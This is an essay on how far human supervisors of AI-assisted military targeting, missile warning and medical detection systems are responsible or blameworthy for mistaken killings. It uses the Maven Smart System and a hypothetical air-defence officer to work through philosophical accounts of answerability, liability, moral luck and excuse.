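# Responsibility and blame of human supervisors of AI-assisted targeting and detection under time pressure

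## Who supervises these systems, and the ways they can be held liable

Armed forces, police services and hospitals use software that sorts through sensor data faster than people can and recommends what to do about it. The software may propose a building for attack, warn of an incoming missile or mark a patch on a scan as a likely tumour. In most such settings, a human supervisor keeps the formal power to approve, reject or stop what the system recommends or does. Sometimes the supervisor follows a wrong recommendation and someone dies as a result. Courts, employers and bereaved families then want to know what the supervisor is responsible for.

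A person is responsible for an outcome when their connection to it means that others can call on them to answer for it. They are blameworthy only if they deserve blame because they acted wrongly, with neither a justification nor an excuse. This distinction matters most when time is short, since a supervisor with seconds to decide can make a lethal mistake that a careful person would also have made.

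### What supervisors see, check and change

A targeting system proposes something to attack, and the attack begins once the supervisor approves it. With a detection system, the supervisor decides whether to believe an alarm, and any harm usually comes one step later, through the actions of a missile crew, a police patrol or a surgeon.

The operator of a missile-warning system watches tracks and alerts that software derives from satellite and radar data. The operator can compare one sensor with another and consider whether an attack is plausible that day, but cannot observe the object directly. The operator controls the report that goes up the chain of command, and may have only minutes to send it.

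Weapon detection systems in schools and public buildings show the reviewer a still image or a few seconds of video, with a box around something in a person's hand. The reviewer can replay the clip, try another camera, cancel the alert or call the police. Once armed officers are on their way, the reviewer has little control over how they treat the person in the picture.

How far a supervisor can check a recommendation depends a good deal on how much evidence they have that does not come from the software. A radiologist usually has far more than a missile-warning operator, who has little beyond what the sensors and the software supply. Radiology software adds a mark or a score to a scan, but the radiologist can also read the scan unaided, compare it with older scans or follow up with another test. Outside emergencies, there is time to do so.

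### From sensor data to an approved target

Public information about the Maven Smart System, the US military's main AI-enabled targeting platform, is detailed enough to trace how a target moves through it. The data company Palantir builds the system, which grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme begun in 2017 to apply AI to drone video. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, reported a senior Pentagon official's count of over 100,000 users in September 2026, up from about 50,000 in January. Mike Clowser, the U.S. Army's lead for Maven training, said that the system was reaching units so fast that training had to speed up to match.

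The software is used within an older human procedure, which Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* describes based on an account by the journalist Shashank Joshi. A commander asks for options. An intelligence directorate builds a database of thousands of possible targets and "no strike" lists of places such as schools. A weaponeer matches targets with munitions, and a lawyer advises the commander on the consequences of various strikes. A planning directorate turns the database into a war plan, from which the operations staff write orders for the units that will carry out the strikes. Maven shortens at least some of these stages.

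*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes how the system handles a target. It draws data from many sources. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, connected 179 in 2024. Computer-vision models search satellite and drone imagery and put a yellow box around each object they classify as a potential target. An analyst reviews the label and confirms or rejects it. A user then selects the detection as a target, and the software ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could strike it by factors such as distance, fuel and time to strike. The user picks one, orders the strike and watches the result on the same feeds. Staff can also use language models to question the data in ordinary sentences and ask for possible courses of action.

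People may have little left to do after the order is given. Rozouvan reported in *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*, based on conversations with Palantir in May 2026, that parts of the platform can run automatically to the point where an operator approves a target and the system links sensor to weapon. In trials, a soldier approved the target on a phone or tablet.

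A supervisor who gives this kind of approval is judging that the object is what the label says, that the law permits an attack on it, and that the chosen weapon will not do excessive harm. The supervisor can check the label against the picture, but will find it much harder to check the records behind the picture, such as an entry that assigns a building to a military base. Officials' preliminary account suggests that an out-of-date record of this kind contributed to the February 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran.

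According to CSIS, the United States used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, ten times what had been possible before. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, repeats a White House total of more than 13,000 for the first 38 days, which is about 340 a day. This average does not show how long anyone looked at any one target, because many teams worked in parallel and staff may have prepared some targets long before.

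CSIS holds that the speed of these systems leaves room for judgement, and there is a sensible argument for this. Drew Cukor, Project Maven's founding director, recalled that staff once spent 97 per cent of their time collecting data and 3 per cent analysing it, so software that does the collecting could free hours for scrutiny. But a command can also use the time saved to process more targets or to cut staff. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a cell of roughly 20 soldiers using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000 staff. The smaller cell has far fewer chances to notice that something is wrong. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) found no evidence that Maven's introduction had reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. That finding counts against the confident claims of Maven's advocates,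 but it does not by itself establish that the software made strikes less accurate.

Even so, the role of AI is likely to grow. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a revised targeting doctrine that allows for greater use of AI in designating targets, according to internal documents seen by Bloomberg (Amoussou, 2026, *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire*).

### In the loop, on the loop, and approval in name only

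A supervisor is *in the loop* when the system acts only after that person approves, and *on the loop* when it acts unless that person stops it. If the supervisor is still deciding when time runs out, the weapon fires only under the second arrangement.

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, defines a "semi-autonomous" weapon as one that engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An "operator-supervised autonomous" weapon can select and engage targets by itself, but is designed to let operators end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* roughly equates "semi-autonomous" with "in the loop" and "operator-supervised" with "on the loop".

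The same hardware can be used with an operator in the loop or on the loop. Just Security gives the example of Anduril's Altius drone, which can carry out a whole mission alone. Anduril has marketed it as having an operator on the loop, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must still make the final decision on each target. Standing orders and settings, which the supervisor rarely writes, therefore determine what happens when the supervisor does not respond.

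Maven fits these categories only by analogy. The directive governs only weapon systems, so software that compiles target lists appears to fall largely outside it. The House Armed Services Committee has proposed extending the directive to mission planning, which one analyst quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* called a "big change". In practice, Maven's users are in the loop. Pentagon policy still requires people to select all targets, according to Defense One.

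That selection does not necessarily amount to control. In September 2026 Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told a human rights commission of the US Congress that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control". Mysyshyn said the person who makes the final decision often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge the recommendation. Oliverio (2026) reported the testimony in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. It suggests a workable test of whether a supervisor has real power to intervene: the supervisor must have access to evidence against the recommendation, have time to weigh it, and be able to stop the action by refusing. If any of these is missing, the approval is nominal, because it could hardly have improved the outcome.

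Approval can also become nominal where all three conditions hold. Klare quotes Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, a London policy institute, who fears that approval could become "a mere formality" through automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice even when other available evidence should raise doubt. A supervisor who could have checked but did not should be judged differently from one who could not have checked, even if their logs look identical.

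Official standards do not settle how much human judgment is required. Directive 3000.09 requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires interfaces that trained operators can readily understand, with clear feedback and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. But "appropriate" has no agreed definition. According to Just Security, American diplomats said in 2016 that the term was deliberately vague because the right amount of judgment varies with the setting. In mid-2026 the White House ordered a review and update of the directive within 90 days.

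Filler argues in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* that control need not be exercised at the last moment, because commanders also exercise it earlier, when they choose a system, set its limits and authorise its use. On this view, someone who sets those limits carefully has delegated the execution but kept the responsibility. The argument is fair for commanders but applies less well to the person at the console, who may have set no limits at all. Filler recognises the danger that people in the chain become "liability-bearing bottlenecks", who answer for the outcome without the practical power to change it.

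### False alarms, misses and wrongful deaths

A false alarm occurs when the system reports a threat or target that is not there, and a miss occurs when it fails to report one that is. Supervisors can repeat either error, correct it, or introduce their own by overruling a system that was right.

Whether a miss or a false alarm is more likely to kill depends on the setting. In cancer screening, a miss can kill by delaying treatment, while a false alarm more often leads to worry and further tests. In targeting, a false alarm can kill directly. In air defence, both errors can kill, since a false alarm endangers the people in the aircraft and a miss endangers the people beneath it. An officer who resolves never to fire on a doubtful track therefore still puts lives at risk.

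In the moral sense, a death is wrongful if the victim still had the right not to be killed and the facts did not justify the death, whatever the killer believed. Lawyers also use "wrongful death" for a civil claim by the victim's relatives, which commonly requires proof of fault. The moral sense does not require fault, and it treats the killer's state of mind as a separate question.

Department of Defense policy defines an "unintended engagement" as force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend as targets. An operator who mistakes a blip for a missile and deliberately fires at it still intends to hit that object. The engagement could therefore be described as either intended or unintended, but the choice of description does not affect whether the people aboard died wrongfully.

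### Three kinds of liability

Liability means that someone can be made to bear a burden because of what happened. After a death, the law and the professions impose three main kinds of liability, though the details vary by country.

| Liability | What it imposes | On whom | Does it normally require fault? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal | Punishment, such as imprisonment, and the condemnation that a conviction carries | Mainly individuals: the supervisor, sometimes a commander | Yes. Serious offences usually require intention, knowledge or recklessness; some require only negligence |
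| Civil | Compensation | The supervisor, an employer, a manufacturer or the state | Often negligence, but some rules, such as those on defective products, can do without it |
| Disciplinary | Loss of rank, command, duties or licence | The holder of the post or licence, including those in charge | Usually a breach of duty, though a commander may lose a post over what subordinates did |

Recklessness here means consciously taking an unjustified risk. Negligence means failing to notice or guard against a risk when a reasonable person would have done so. Criminal, civil and disciplinary liability are decided separately, so even if a court acquits a supervisor, the employer may still pay the victim's family and superiors may still remove the supervisor from duty.

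Fault is hardest to identify in disciplinary liability. Filler describes a US Navy captain who is asleep in her cabin when a negligent collision occurs. The Navy relieves her of command, Filler writes, because command is inseparable from responsibility, which sounds like liability without fault. But Filler adds that the Navy removes leaders when they fail to build organisations that can act responsibly without constant supervision, and that failure is a fault that precedes the collision. The first explanation would justify relieving a captain who had trained her crew well and was unlucky, but the second would not.

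Records help to a limited extent with all three kinds of liability. Filler separates traceability, the ability to reconstruct how a system reached its output, from accountability, which requires a person to answer for the result. Joseph Chapa, a former officer and scholar of military ethics who testified alongside Mysyshyn, warned that complex systems can make such reconstruction difficult. Even when no one can explain why the model chose its label, a log can show what was on the screen, for how long, and when the supervisor pressed the button, which is often more useful evidence for judging the supervisor.

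Policy so far covers who is responsible more than what should follow from that responsibility. Directive 3000.09 requires those who authorise or operate these weapons to do so "with appropriate care", but it sets no punishment or compensation for a death. A Senate draft of the 2027 defence bill, quoted in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, would have commanders and operators exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". A person could be responsible in that sense without having done anything wrong.

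### The air-defence officer

In a hypothetical case, an air-defence officer on watch in wartime sees a track heading towards the people the officer is there to protect, and the system labels it a missile. The officer has 40 seconds, which is enough time to read the track's speed, height and course, and perhaps to try one radio call, but not to consult a superior. The officer is in the loop, so no interceptor will launch without an order. The officer orders the launch, and the interceptor hits an airliner, killing everyone aboard.

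Designers and policymakers anticipate emergencies of this general kind. Directive 3000.09 exempts certain operator-supervised weapons from its most senior level of review when they defend crewed platforms or staffed installations against attacks that leave very little time to respond. The exemption covers weapons that engage "materiel targets", meaning equipment such as an incoming missile. It was never meant to cover an airliner full of passengers, but only a label and a few numbers on the officer's screen distinguished the airliner from such a target.

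The passengers had done nothing to lose their right not to be killed, and the facts did not justify killing them, so their deaths were wrongful. The officer gave the order that caused the deaths, so the officer is responsible for them and can properly be called on to answer for them. The remaining questions are whether the officer is also to blame and which of the three liabilities should depend on that.

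## Responsible for a death without being to blame for it

Calling the air-defence officer responsible for the deaths on the airliner can mean that the officer caused them, had duties connected with them or has to answer for them. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a handbook chapter, illustrates some of these differences with a scientist who handles a glass tube of poison in a laboratory. A fly gets into her eye, she stumbles, the tube breaks and her colleagues die. She is *causally* responsible because what she did was part of the course of events that killed them. She also has *role* responsibility, meaning the duties that come with her job, such as sealing the room and checking the tubes for cracks. In the chapter's terms, she is *morally* responsible only in a second version of the story, where she drops the tube on purpose, which makes her a proper candidate for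 condemnation or punishment.

The officer caused the deaths by ordering the launch. The engineers who built the classifier and the pilot who chose that route also caused them, more remotely, so causal responsibility alone picks out too many people to be very useful. The officer's role responsibility is to protect the people below and to avoid firing on civil aircraft. The officer had those duties even on nights when nothing happened, and may have carried them out perfectly on the night of the launch. The remaining sense of responsibility is *answerability*, which means that others can properly call on the officer to account for the deaths. The handbook chapter has no separate category for answerability, because its scheme goes directly from causing a harm to being a candidate for punishment.

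### Having to answer, and having no good answer

In *Legal and Moral Responsibility* (2009), Antony Duff, a philosopher of criminal law, uses the example of a damaged car to separate answerability from blame. A driver admits to the owner of a parked car that he drove into it. The owner should not blame the driver yet, but can expect an explanation, and can criticise him if he shrugs and walks off. The driver may have a justification, such as that hitting the car was the only way to avoid a small boy who ran into the road. Or he may have an excuse, such as that the steering suddenly failed despite careful maintenance. Either reply averts blame but concedes that he did the damage. A driver who had an unforeseeable fit at the wheel can instead reply that he has nothing to answer for.

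Duff uses "liability" only for the position of someone who has no adequate answer and is therefore open to blame or, in court, to conviction, though the word can also cover compensation and discipline. A driver who swerved to spare a snail has an answer, but not an adequate one. The officer who says "the system labelled it a missile and I had 40 seconds" is offering an excuse while accepting that they launched the interceptor. Whether the excuse succeeds depends on what a careful officer would have done, but the officer owes an answer either way.

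According to Duff, moral answerability is typically strict, meaning that people must answer even for harm they cause by a faultless accident. But in a criminal court, defendants usually have no offence to answer for until the prosecution proves that they did the prohibited thing with the required state of mind. The officer may therefore owe the passengers' families an explanation even though no criminal court is yet entitled to demand one.

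Other philosophers use "answerability" more narrowly. Shoemaker's *Responsibility From the Margins* distinguishes three types of responsibility. *Attributability* concerns the character traits that someone's conduct expresses, and the fitting responses are admiration and disdain. *Answerability* concerns a person's judgements about which reasons are worth acting on, and the fitting responses are pride and regret. *Accountability* concerns regard for other people. Smith's *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (2012) quotes an earlier definition by Shoemaker that links accountability to sanctions, from angry reproach to public shaming, for flouting the demands that define a relationship.

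The officer can be responsible in one of these senses without being responsible in the others. The launch might not reflect badly on the officer's character. But the officer judged that the danger to the people below outweighed the chance of a mistake, and others can ask the officer to defend that judgement. If the officer also made every check that 40 seconds allowed, then the officer showed the passengers the regard they were owed, and sanctions would be inappropriate.

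Smith doubts that there are three types of moral responsibility, and argues that answerability is the only one. In Shoemaker's examples, one husband gives his wife the same unwanted carnations every year and another has a string of affairs. They deserve very different reactions, but Smith attributes the difference to how serious each failure is. The officer has to answer for the launch on both Smith's view and Shoemaker's.

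Smith and Shoemaker both hold that people are answerable only for what reflects their judgement. Kiener disagrees, and this dispute matters more for supervisors than the one between Smith and Shoemaker. A careful lorry driver who hits a child made no judgement in favour of hitting anyone, and Kiener reports in *AI and Responsibility* that Shoemaker explicitly denies that such a driver is answerable. On Kiener's account, people are answerable for a harm if they caused it and already had an obligation to guard against harm of that type, even if they met the obligation in full and were simply unlucky. The officer is answerable on all these theories, because the launch was a decision made for reasons. The theories may differ on a supervisor who was still reading the screen when an on-the-loop system fired.

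### The conscientious driver

In *The Basis of Moral Liability to Defensive Killing*, McMahan (2005) imagines a driver who keeps his car well maintained and always drives cautiously. One day freak circumstances send the car out of control towards a pedestrian, who can save herself only by blowing it up with the driver inside. The driver meant no harm and was neither reckless nor negligent. McMahan nonetheless holds him responsible for the threat, because he chose to drive for his own ends, knowing that this carried a tiny risk to other people. He concludes that the pedestrian may kill the driver in self-defence without wronging him.

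McMahan concedes that this difference between the driver and the pedestrian is of "comparatively slight moral significance". It is decisive only because the harm is a death, which they cannot divide between them. If the pedestrian could save both lives by accepting a minor injury, she might have to accept it.

A companion case shows what makes the driver responsible. A man is about to make a call on a mobile phone that a villain has secretly rigged to detonate a bomb beside someone else when he presses "send". He poses as deadly a threat as the driver does and acts just as voluntarily, but McMahan thinks he is not responsible for the threat at all, because phoning is not a risky type of activity and he had no way to foresee the danger. Otsuka (2013), in *The Moral Responsibility Account of Liability to Defensive Killing*, makes the general point that people who threaten others can be blameless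 either because they are not responsible or despite being responsible.

Supervisors can fall on either side of that line. Anyone who approves targets knows that approvals sometimes kill the wrong people. But an annotator who confirms vehicle labels for what appears to be a traffic survey, unaware that the labels feed a strike list, is much closer to the man with the phone.

The driver's case only partly fits the air-defence officer's, because the officer fired on purpose. In a closer case that McMahan discusses, a frightened householder has reason to think that a murderer is hiding nearby. The householder lunges with a knife at the murderer's harmless twin, who has only knocked to ask to use a telephone. Most people believe that the twin may kill the householder if that is the only way to save himself, even though the householder's mistake is reasonable. If they are right, someone who deliberately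 acts on a reasonable mistake is no better protected from being killed in self-defence than a driver who loses control of a car.

The officer also resembles an ambulance driver, since both impose risks that other people want them to impose. McMahan doubts that serving such a good purpose removes their responsibility when things go wrong, because people also drive to take a child to the doctor or a sick dog to the vet, and there is no principled point along that spectrum at which responsibility would begin. An ambulance driver whose vehicle is about to hit a pedestrian is, like the other drivers on the spectrum, about to do something that the facts do not justify.

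McMahan's claim concerns whom people may harm to stop a threat, not whom a state should punish or who should pay once the threat has killed someone. McMahan distinguishes liability to defensive harm from desert. If someone deserves harm, there is a reason to harm them even when nobody needs to be hurt, but liability implies no such reason. Harming the officer after the interceptor has hit the airliner saves no one, so the driver's case does not support punishment. McMahan comments only briefly on compensation, suggesting that tort law would fit our sense of corrective justice better if it made such a driver pay, though lawmakers must also weigh the consequences.

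Some philosophers deny even that the driver is liable to be killed in self-defense. They hold the culpability account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts with more permissive views, and reason that driving was permissible given the evidence. Many find this too restrictive, since it seems to forbid the pedestrian to save herself. But one can accept the account's conclusion about killing and still agree that the driver has something to answer for.

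### From the driver to the supervisor

The driver's case suggests an argument about people who supervise lethal systems:

1. The supervisor voluntarily accepted a role in approving or stopping lethal action.
2. That role foreseeably imposes a risk of killing someone by mistake.
3. This death realised that risk, through the supervisor's decision.
4. The supervisor is therefore responsible for the death.

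None of the premises is about fault, so the argument cannot establish that the supervisor is to blame. All three premises hold for an officer who volunteered for air defence. They are harder to defend for other supervisors.

**A conscript** at the same console gives the same order with the same risk of a mistaken launch, but did not volunteer for the role. Refusing may have carried a severe penalty. *The Responsibility Dilemma for Killing in War* (Lazar, 2010) notes that Iraqi conscripts faced the death penalty for desertion during both Gulf wars. In McMahan's theory, as Lazar explains it, duress is an excuse that removes culpability but not minimal responsibility, which requires only some self-control, a capacity for rational choice, and a voluntary choice that foreseeably contributed to the threat. A conscript who decides to fire normally makes such a choice at the console.

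So the first premise is stronger than the conclusion needs. Kiener's test leads to the same result, because anyone who controls a weapon has a duty to guard against killing bystanders, however they came to control it. Voluntary acceptance still affects what others can fairly ask of the person afterwards, since a volunteer who took the post, with its pay and known risks, has less reason to complain about bearing some of the burden.

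**A supervisor who could not have changed the outcome** may have accepted the role freely and known its risks, so the doubt falls on the third premise. If the approval button was not connected to the launcher and the weapon would have fired anyway, the death did not come about through the supervisor's decision, and the argument fails. The supervisor may still have to answer for pressing a button that seemed to work. Someone who knowingly accepts a post with no power to stop anything also has to answer for helping to make an uncontrolled system look as if a human controlled it.

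The case is different if a second officer stood ready to fire a moment later. Refusal would have saved nobody, but the interceptor still flew on the first officer's order. A supervisor can also be responsible for a death when the error was impossible to detect. If a refusal would have stopped the launch, the death still came about through the approval, though the supervisor's lack of information bears on blame.

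A supervisor who merely failed to press stop contributed by an omission. Many other people also failed to stop the launch, but the supervisor had role responsibility for stopping it. The handbook chapter describes the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized outside the port of Zeebrugge in 1987 with the loss of nearly 200 lives. One crew member had gone to sleep and left the doors open, and someone else had not checked that they were closed. Neither actively damaged the ship, but both failed to do their jobs.

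The third premise therefore has to cover failures to do what the role required, as well as decisions, but not failures to do the impossible. If the system allowed too little time for anyone to read the alert and react, the supervisor could not have stopped the weapon. The hard case is the supervisor who had a brief but real chance to stop it and was still reading when it fired. This supervisor expressed no view about reasons by running out of time, so is probably not responsible under Smith's and Shoemaker's theories. Under Kiener's theory, the supervisor is responsible, provided that an omission can count as a cause. Kiener's verdict seems better, because the supervisor was there to prevent exactly this kind of death and the family can reasonably ask what happened in those seconds.

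With these corrections, a supervisor is responsible for a wrongful death if the role carried a foreseeable risk of mistaken killing and the death resulted either from the supervisor's own choice or from their failure to prevent it when they really could have.

### Does this make too many people responsible?

Lazar objects that a standard as low as McMahan's would make far too many people permissible targets. A large American aircraft carrier has a crew of more than 5,500 but only 60 to 80 aircraft. Much of the crew never launches an attack, and the cooks and mechanics make contributions that are small and individually unnecessary. Taxpayers, voters and the mathematics teacher whose pupil becomes a gunner also make contributions of this kind. If such a contribution is enough to make an enemy cook a permissible target, many civilians are permissible targets too. A standard high enough to protect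 those civilians would also protect many soldiers, making even a just war practically impossible to fight. Lazar calls this the responsibility dilemma.

Many people contribute to an AI-assisted strike, including the annotators and engineers, the officials who bought the system, the analyst who left an old entry in a database, and the public that paid for it. Calling the supervisor responsible may therefore seem to say very little.

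McMahan replies that responsibility comes in degrees, and that the harm one may do to a person must be proportionate to that person's responsibility. Lazar illustrates this with someone who is trying to take another person's vase. The owner could break a bottle over the taker's head, which is sure to stop them, or kick them in the shins, which might fail. The owner may use the bottle if the taker is culpable, but should settle for the kick if the taker is only minimally responsible.

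Lazar does not think this reply succeeds, because McMahan also holds that when a threat is grave enough, even a very slight difference in responsibility can decide who may be killed. It is then hard to explain why slight responsibility is enough to justify killing a soldier but not a civilian. This is a serious problem for anyone who uses minimal responsibility to justify killing, since killing cannot be reduced in proportion to a person's responsibility.

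The objection is weaker against answerability, because its burdens can be large or small. A supervisor may owe the family a full account in person, while an engineer owes investigators a technical explanation and a taxpayer owes only a share of whatever the state pays. Kiener accepts that AI leaves many people answerable for the same harm, and calls this responsibility "abundance". Requiring a prior obligation also reduces the number of people who are answerable. It excludes the mathematics teacher, who had no duty to guard against a gunner's mistakes, but not the analyst, who had a duty to keep the database accurate.

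When many people contribute to a disaster, as on the ferry, it can be very hard in practice to establish who was responsible for what, and to what extent. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. The supervisor is often the easiest person to identify, because the log records their approval. Even though this does not make the supervisor the most responsible person, investigators who look no further than the log will tend to assume that it does.

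### Agent-regret and moral luck

Bernard Williams considered how a lorry driver would feel after running over a child through no fault of his own. He expected the driver to feel what he called *agent-regret*. *Is Agent-Regret Rational?* (Sussman 2014) describes this as distress at the bad consequences of acts for which a person is causally but not morally responsible. A bystander can regret that the child died, but only the driver can regret having killed the child. Guilt also involves the thought that one did wrong. In a passage that the legal theorist Voyiakis quotes, Williams writes that our sympathy for the driver presupposes "something special about his relation to the happening", which his lack of fault does not remove.

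A driver can feel agent-regret without mistaking causing a death for doing wrong, because the thought "I killed a child" is true and can be distressing by itself. Still, agent-regret is weak evidence that someone is answerable, because people also reproach themselves over deaths they had no part in, as survivors of accidents sometimes do. The feeling is consistent with the claim that the driver has something to answer for, but arguments such as Kiener's are needed to support that claim.

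The driver's case is part of a wider debate about *moral luck*, which is luck that seems to affect how we should judge people morally. Nagel (1979) starts from the intuition that moral assessment should not depend on factors beyond a person's control. A standard test, from the discussion of Nagel's *Moral luck* (1976), involves two otherwise conscientious drivers who forget to have their brakes checked. Both drivers' brakes fail, but only one has a child in their path. We are tempted to judge that driver more harshly, though both were equally careless.

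Suppose two air-defence officers see identical tracks, make identical checks and fire, and one destroys a missile while the other destroys an airliner. If neither could have known more, it is hard to see how one could deserve more blame. An air force that decorated one and punished the other would be treating them differently because of luck. Yet only one of them has killed innocent people and must answer for those deaths. Luck can therefore determine what a person is responsible for without changing what they are to blame for. This distinction resolves much of the puzzle in the officers' case, but not in the case of the brakes, where both drivers are at fault and the dispute is about how much blame the unlucky one deserves.

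### What a blameless supervisor owes

Kiener bases the duties of people who are not to blame on an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner. When people fail to do what they had reason to do, that reason becomes a reason to do the next best thing. Parents who could not take their children to the beach today have reason to take them tomorrow, or at least to say sorry. The lorry driver had every reason to avoid hitting the child. Now that he has hit the child, he owes the parents an explanation, an acknowledgement of his part in the death, and some assurance that he took proper care and takes their loss seriously. If he calls it bad luck and drives on, he disrespects them, and they can blame him for that, though not for the accident.

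Kiener presents this as the best explanation of such cases but does not claim to have proved it. A rival account, that compassion would require much the same of anyone at the scene, does not explain why the parents can insist on hearing from the driver in particular. A passer-by could report what happened, but the driver can also tell them why he drove as he did and what he did to avoid an accident.

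Kiener thinks the lorry driver may need to say only that he did his best and that the failure was beyond his control. The air-defence officer cannot say quite the same, because the officer chose to launch. An honest account would cover what the screen showed, which checks the officer made or left out, and why firing seemed better than waiting. Some of this may be secret, and a lawyer may advise silence while a prosecution is possible. The state that put the officer at the console should then give the family as much of the account as it can.

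An apology is more awkward, because people commonly take it as an admission of wrongdoing. Saracino (2024), in *Sorry for Being Right*, argues that states can owe apologies even for justified acts that harmed innocent people, because there is a duty to relieve the suffering of the blameless. If so, an apology is at least as fitting when the facts did not justify the killing and the officer only has an excuse. The wording matters because the family deserves the truth. A careful officer can truthfully say "I am sorry that I killed your daughter", but not "I am sorry I was careless".

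An apology can also help the person who makes it. Cohen's *Apology as Self-Repair* discusses an American veteran of the Iraq war who contacted a family to apologise after he and his unit had gravely injured them. Cohen argues that an apology can help such a person separate themselves from what they did. This benefit doesn't give anyone a right to the family's time, and relatives should be able to refuse contact.

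The supervisor can do their share of the repair without paying money, for example by helping investigators find the fault or training the next crew to recognise it. The people who chose the system and wrote its procedures have a share too. Whether someone who is responsible but not to blame should also have to pay is a separate question.

Other people also have to decide how to treat the supervisor. In *Agent-regret, accidents, and respect*, Wojtowicz argues that we should learn to respond without blame to people who cause harm through no fault of their own. She looks to tort law for guidance, and to restorative justice, which can bring together those who caused a harm and those who suffered it. Colleagues who tell the officer "it wasn't your fault" may be right, but if they also tell the officer to forget about it, they make it harder for the officer to do what the families can still reasonably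 ask.

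## What makes a supervisor blameworthy for a mistaken killing

Colleagues who tell the air-defence officer "it wasn't your fault" could mean that firing was the right decision, or that it was the wrong decision but the officer has a good excuse. Which is true depends partly on what "wrong" means when people act without knowing all the facts.

### Three senses of "wrong"

The philosopher Derek Parfit thought that "wrong" has several senses in such cases. The Philosophers' Magazine's *Not Knowing Everything That Matters* quotes his definitions, which all build on an ordinary sense of the word, roughly that one mustn't do the thing:

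- An act is wrong in the *fact-relative* sense if it would be wrong in the ordinary sense were the person to know all the morally relevant facts.
- It is wrong in the *evidence-relative* sense if it would be wrong in the ordinary sense were the person to believe what the available evidence gives decisive reason to believe, and were those beliefs true.
- It is wrong in the *belief-relative* sense if it would be wrong in the ordinary sense were the person's actual beliefs about the facts true.

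In the magazine's example, someone takes a baby's candy and throws it in the dirt for fun, unaware that the candy contains a deadly poison. This saves the baby's life, so the act is not wrong given the facts, but it is wrong given what the person believed, and we can criticise them for it.

The officer who shot down the airliner acted wrongly in the fact-relative sense. But suppose the track's speed, height and course all fitted a missile and nobody answered the radio call. If that evidence was strong enough to support firing, the launch was not wrong in the evidence-relative sense. It was not wrong in the belief-relative sense either, because the officer believed the track was a missile.

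Suppose instead that the track was slowly climbing, as an airliner does after take-off, and that the officer overlooked this. The launch would be wrong given the evidence, but still not wrong given the officer's beliefs. An officer who took the track for an airliner and fired out of spite would act wrongly in the belief-relative sense, even if the interceptor destroyed what was in fact a missile.

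The evidence relevant to judging a supervisor is what the supervisor had, plus whatever reasonable checks would have turned up in the time available. An air traffic controller 100 kilometres away may have known the flight number, but the officer could not have obtained it in 40 seconds.

The option that the evidence supports is not always the one most likely to be best in fact. *Revisiting the Argument from Action Guidance* (Fox 2019) retells a case devised by the philosopher Frank Jackson, in which a doctor has three pills. Pill B will greatly improve the patient's condition without curing it. One of the other two, A and C, will cure the patient completely and the other will kill, but the doctor cannot tell which is which. The doctor should surely prescribe B, despite knowing that one of the other pills would do better.

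An officer who can only fire or hold fire has no equivalent of pill B, but an alarm that sends people to shelters might provide one. If the track is a missile, firing would save everyone, while the shelters would save only most people. If it is an airliner, holding fire would harm nobody, but the rush to the shelters would injure a few. Sounding the alarm therefore never has the best outcome, but it may be the only option that does not risk hundreds of lives. An investigator who asks only which option would have had the best outcome will always fault an officer who chose the alarm, even when it was the right choice on the evidence.

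### Justified, or wrong but excused

Philosophers disagree about which sense settles what a person ought to do. Fox describes a doctor, Jill, whose careful research suggests that one pill is the cure and another is lethal, but the reverse is true. *Objectivists* hold that what we ought to do depends on all the facts, so Jill ought to prescribe the pill that looks lethal. *Perspectivists* hold that it depends on the facts as they appear to us, so she ought to prescribe the one that looks like the cure.

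If the evidence supported firing, perspectivists will say the officer did what an officer ought to do and so has a justification, while objectivists will say the officer acted wrongly but has an excuse.

Objectivists can appeal to how advice works. If the controller had broken in on the radio and shouted "you mustn't fire", that would have been true, apparently because of the facts and not anything on the officer's screen. A perspectivist can reply that the shout would have given the officer new evidence. Fox argues against objectivism that a theory of what we ought to do must be able to guide people correctly at least sometimes, and that an objectivist theory never could. Way and Whiting, in *Perspectivism and the Argument from Guidance*, defend objectivists by arguing that their view is compatible with this requirement.

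One compromise is to say that the officer ought to fire in one sense and ought not to in another. Fox objects that people deciding what to do need a single answer, and an officer with 40 seconds certainly does. The objection is much weaker after the event, because investigators and relatives are no longer deciding whether to fire. They can ask separately whether the facts justified the launch and whether the evidence did.

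The passengers died wrongfully on either view, but the two camps differ on whether their families can say that the officer wronged them. If the officer was justified, the families suffered a terrible loss through a permissible act. There is nothing to forgive, and another officer with the same evidence should do the same. If the officer was only excused, the families can say that the officer wronged the passengers, although nobody should hold it against the officer.

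Neither verdict makes the officer blameworthy. Picek (2014), in *Technology, Ethical Responsibility, and Blameworthiness in Just War Theory*, distinguishes whether an action is permissible from whether the actor is to blame. In his view, new technology cannot make an impermissible use of force permissible, but it can change who is to blame for it.

### Control and knowledge

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), philosophers usually hold that a person deserves blame for a wrong act only if they had enough control over it and were suitably aware of what they were doing. Most writers in this debate use "responsible" to mean open to praise or blame, so their conclusions don't cover who has to answer for a death.

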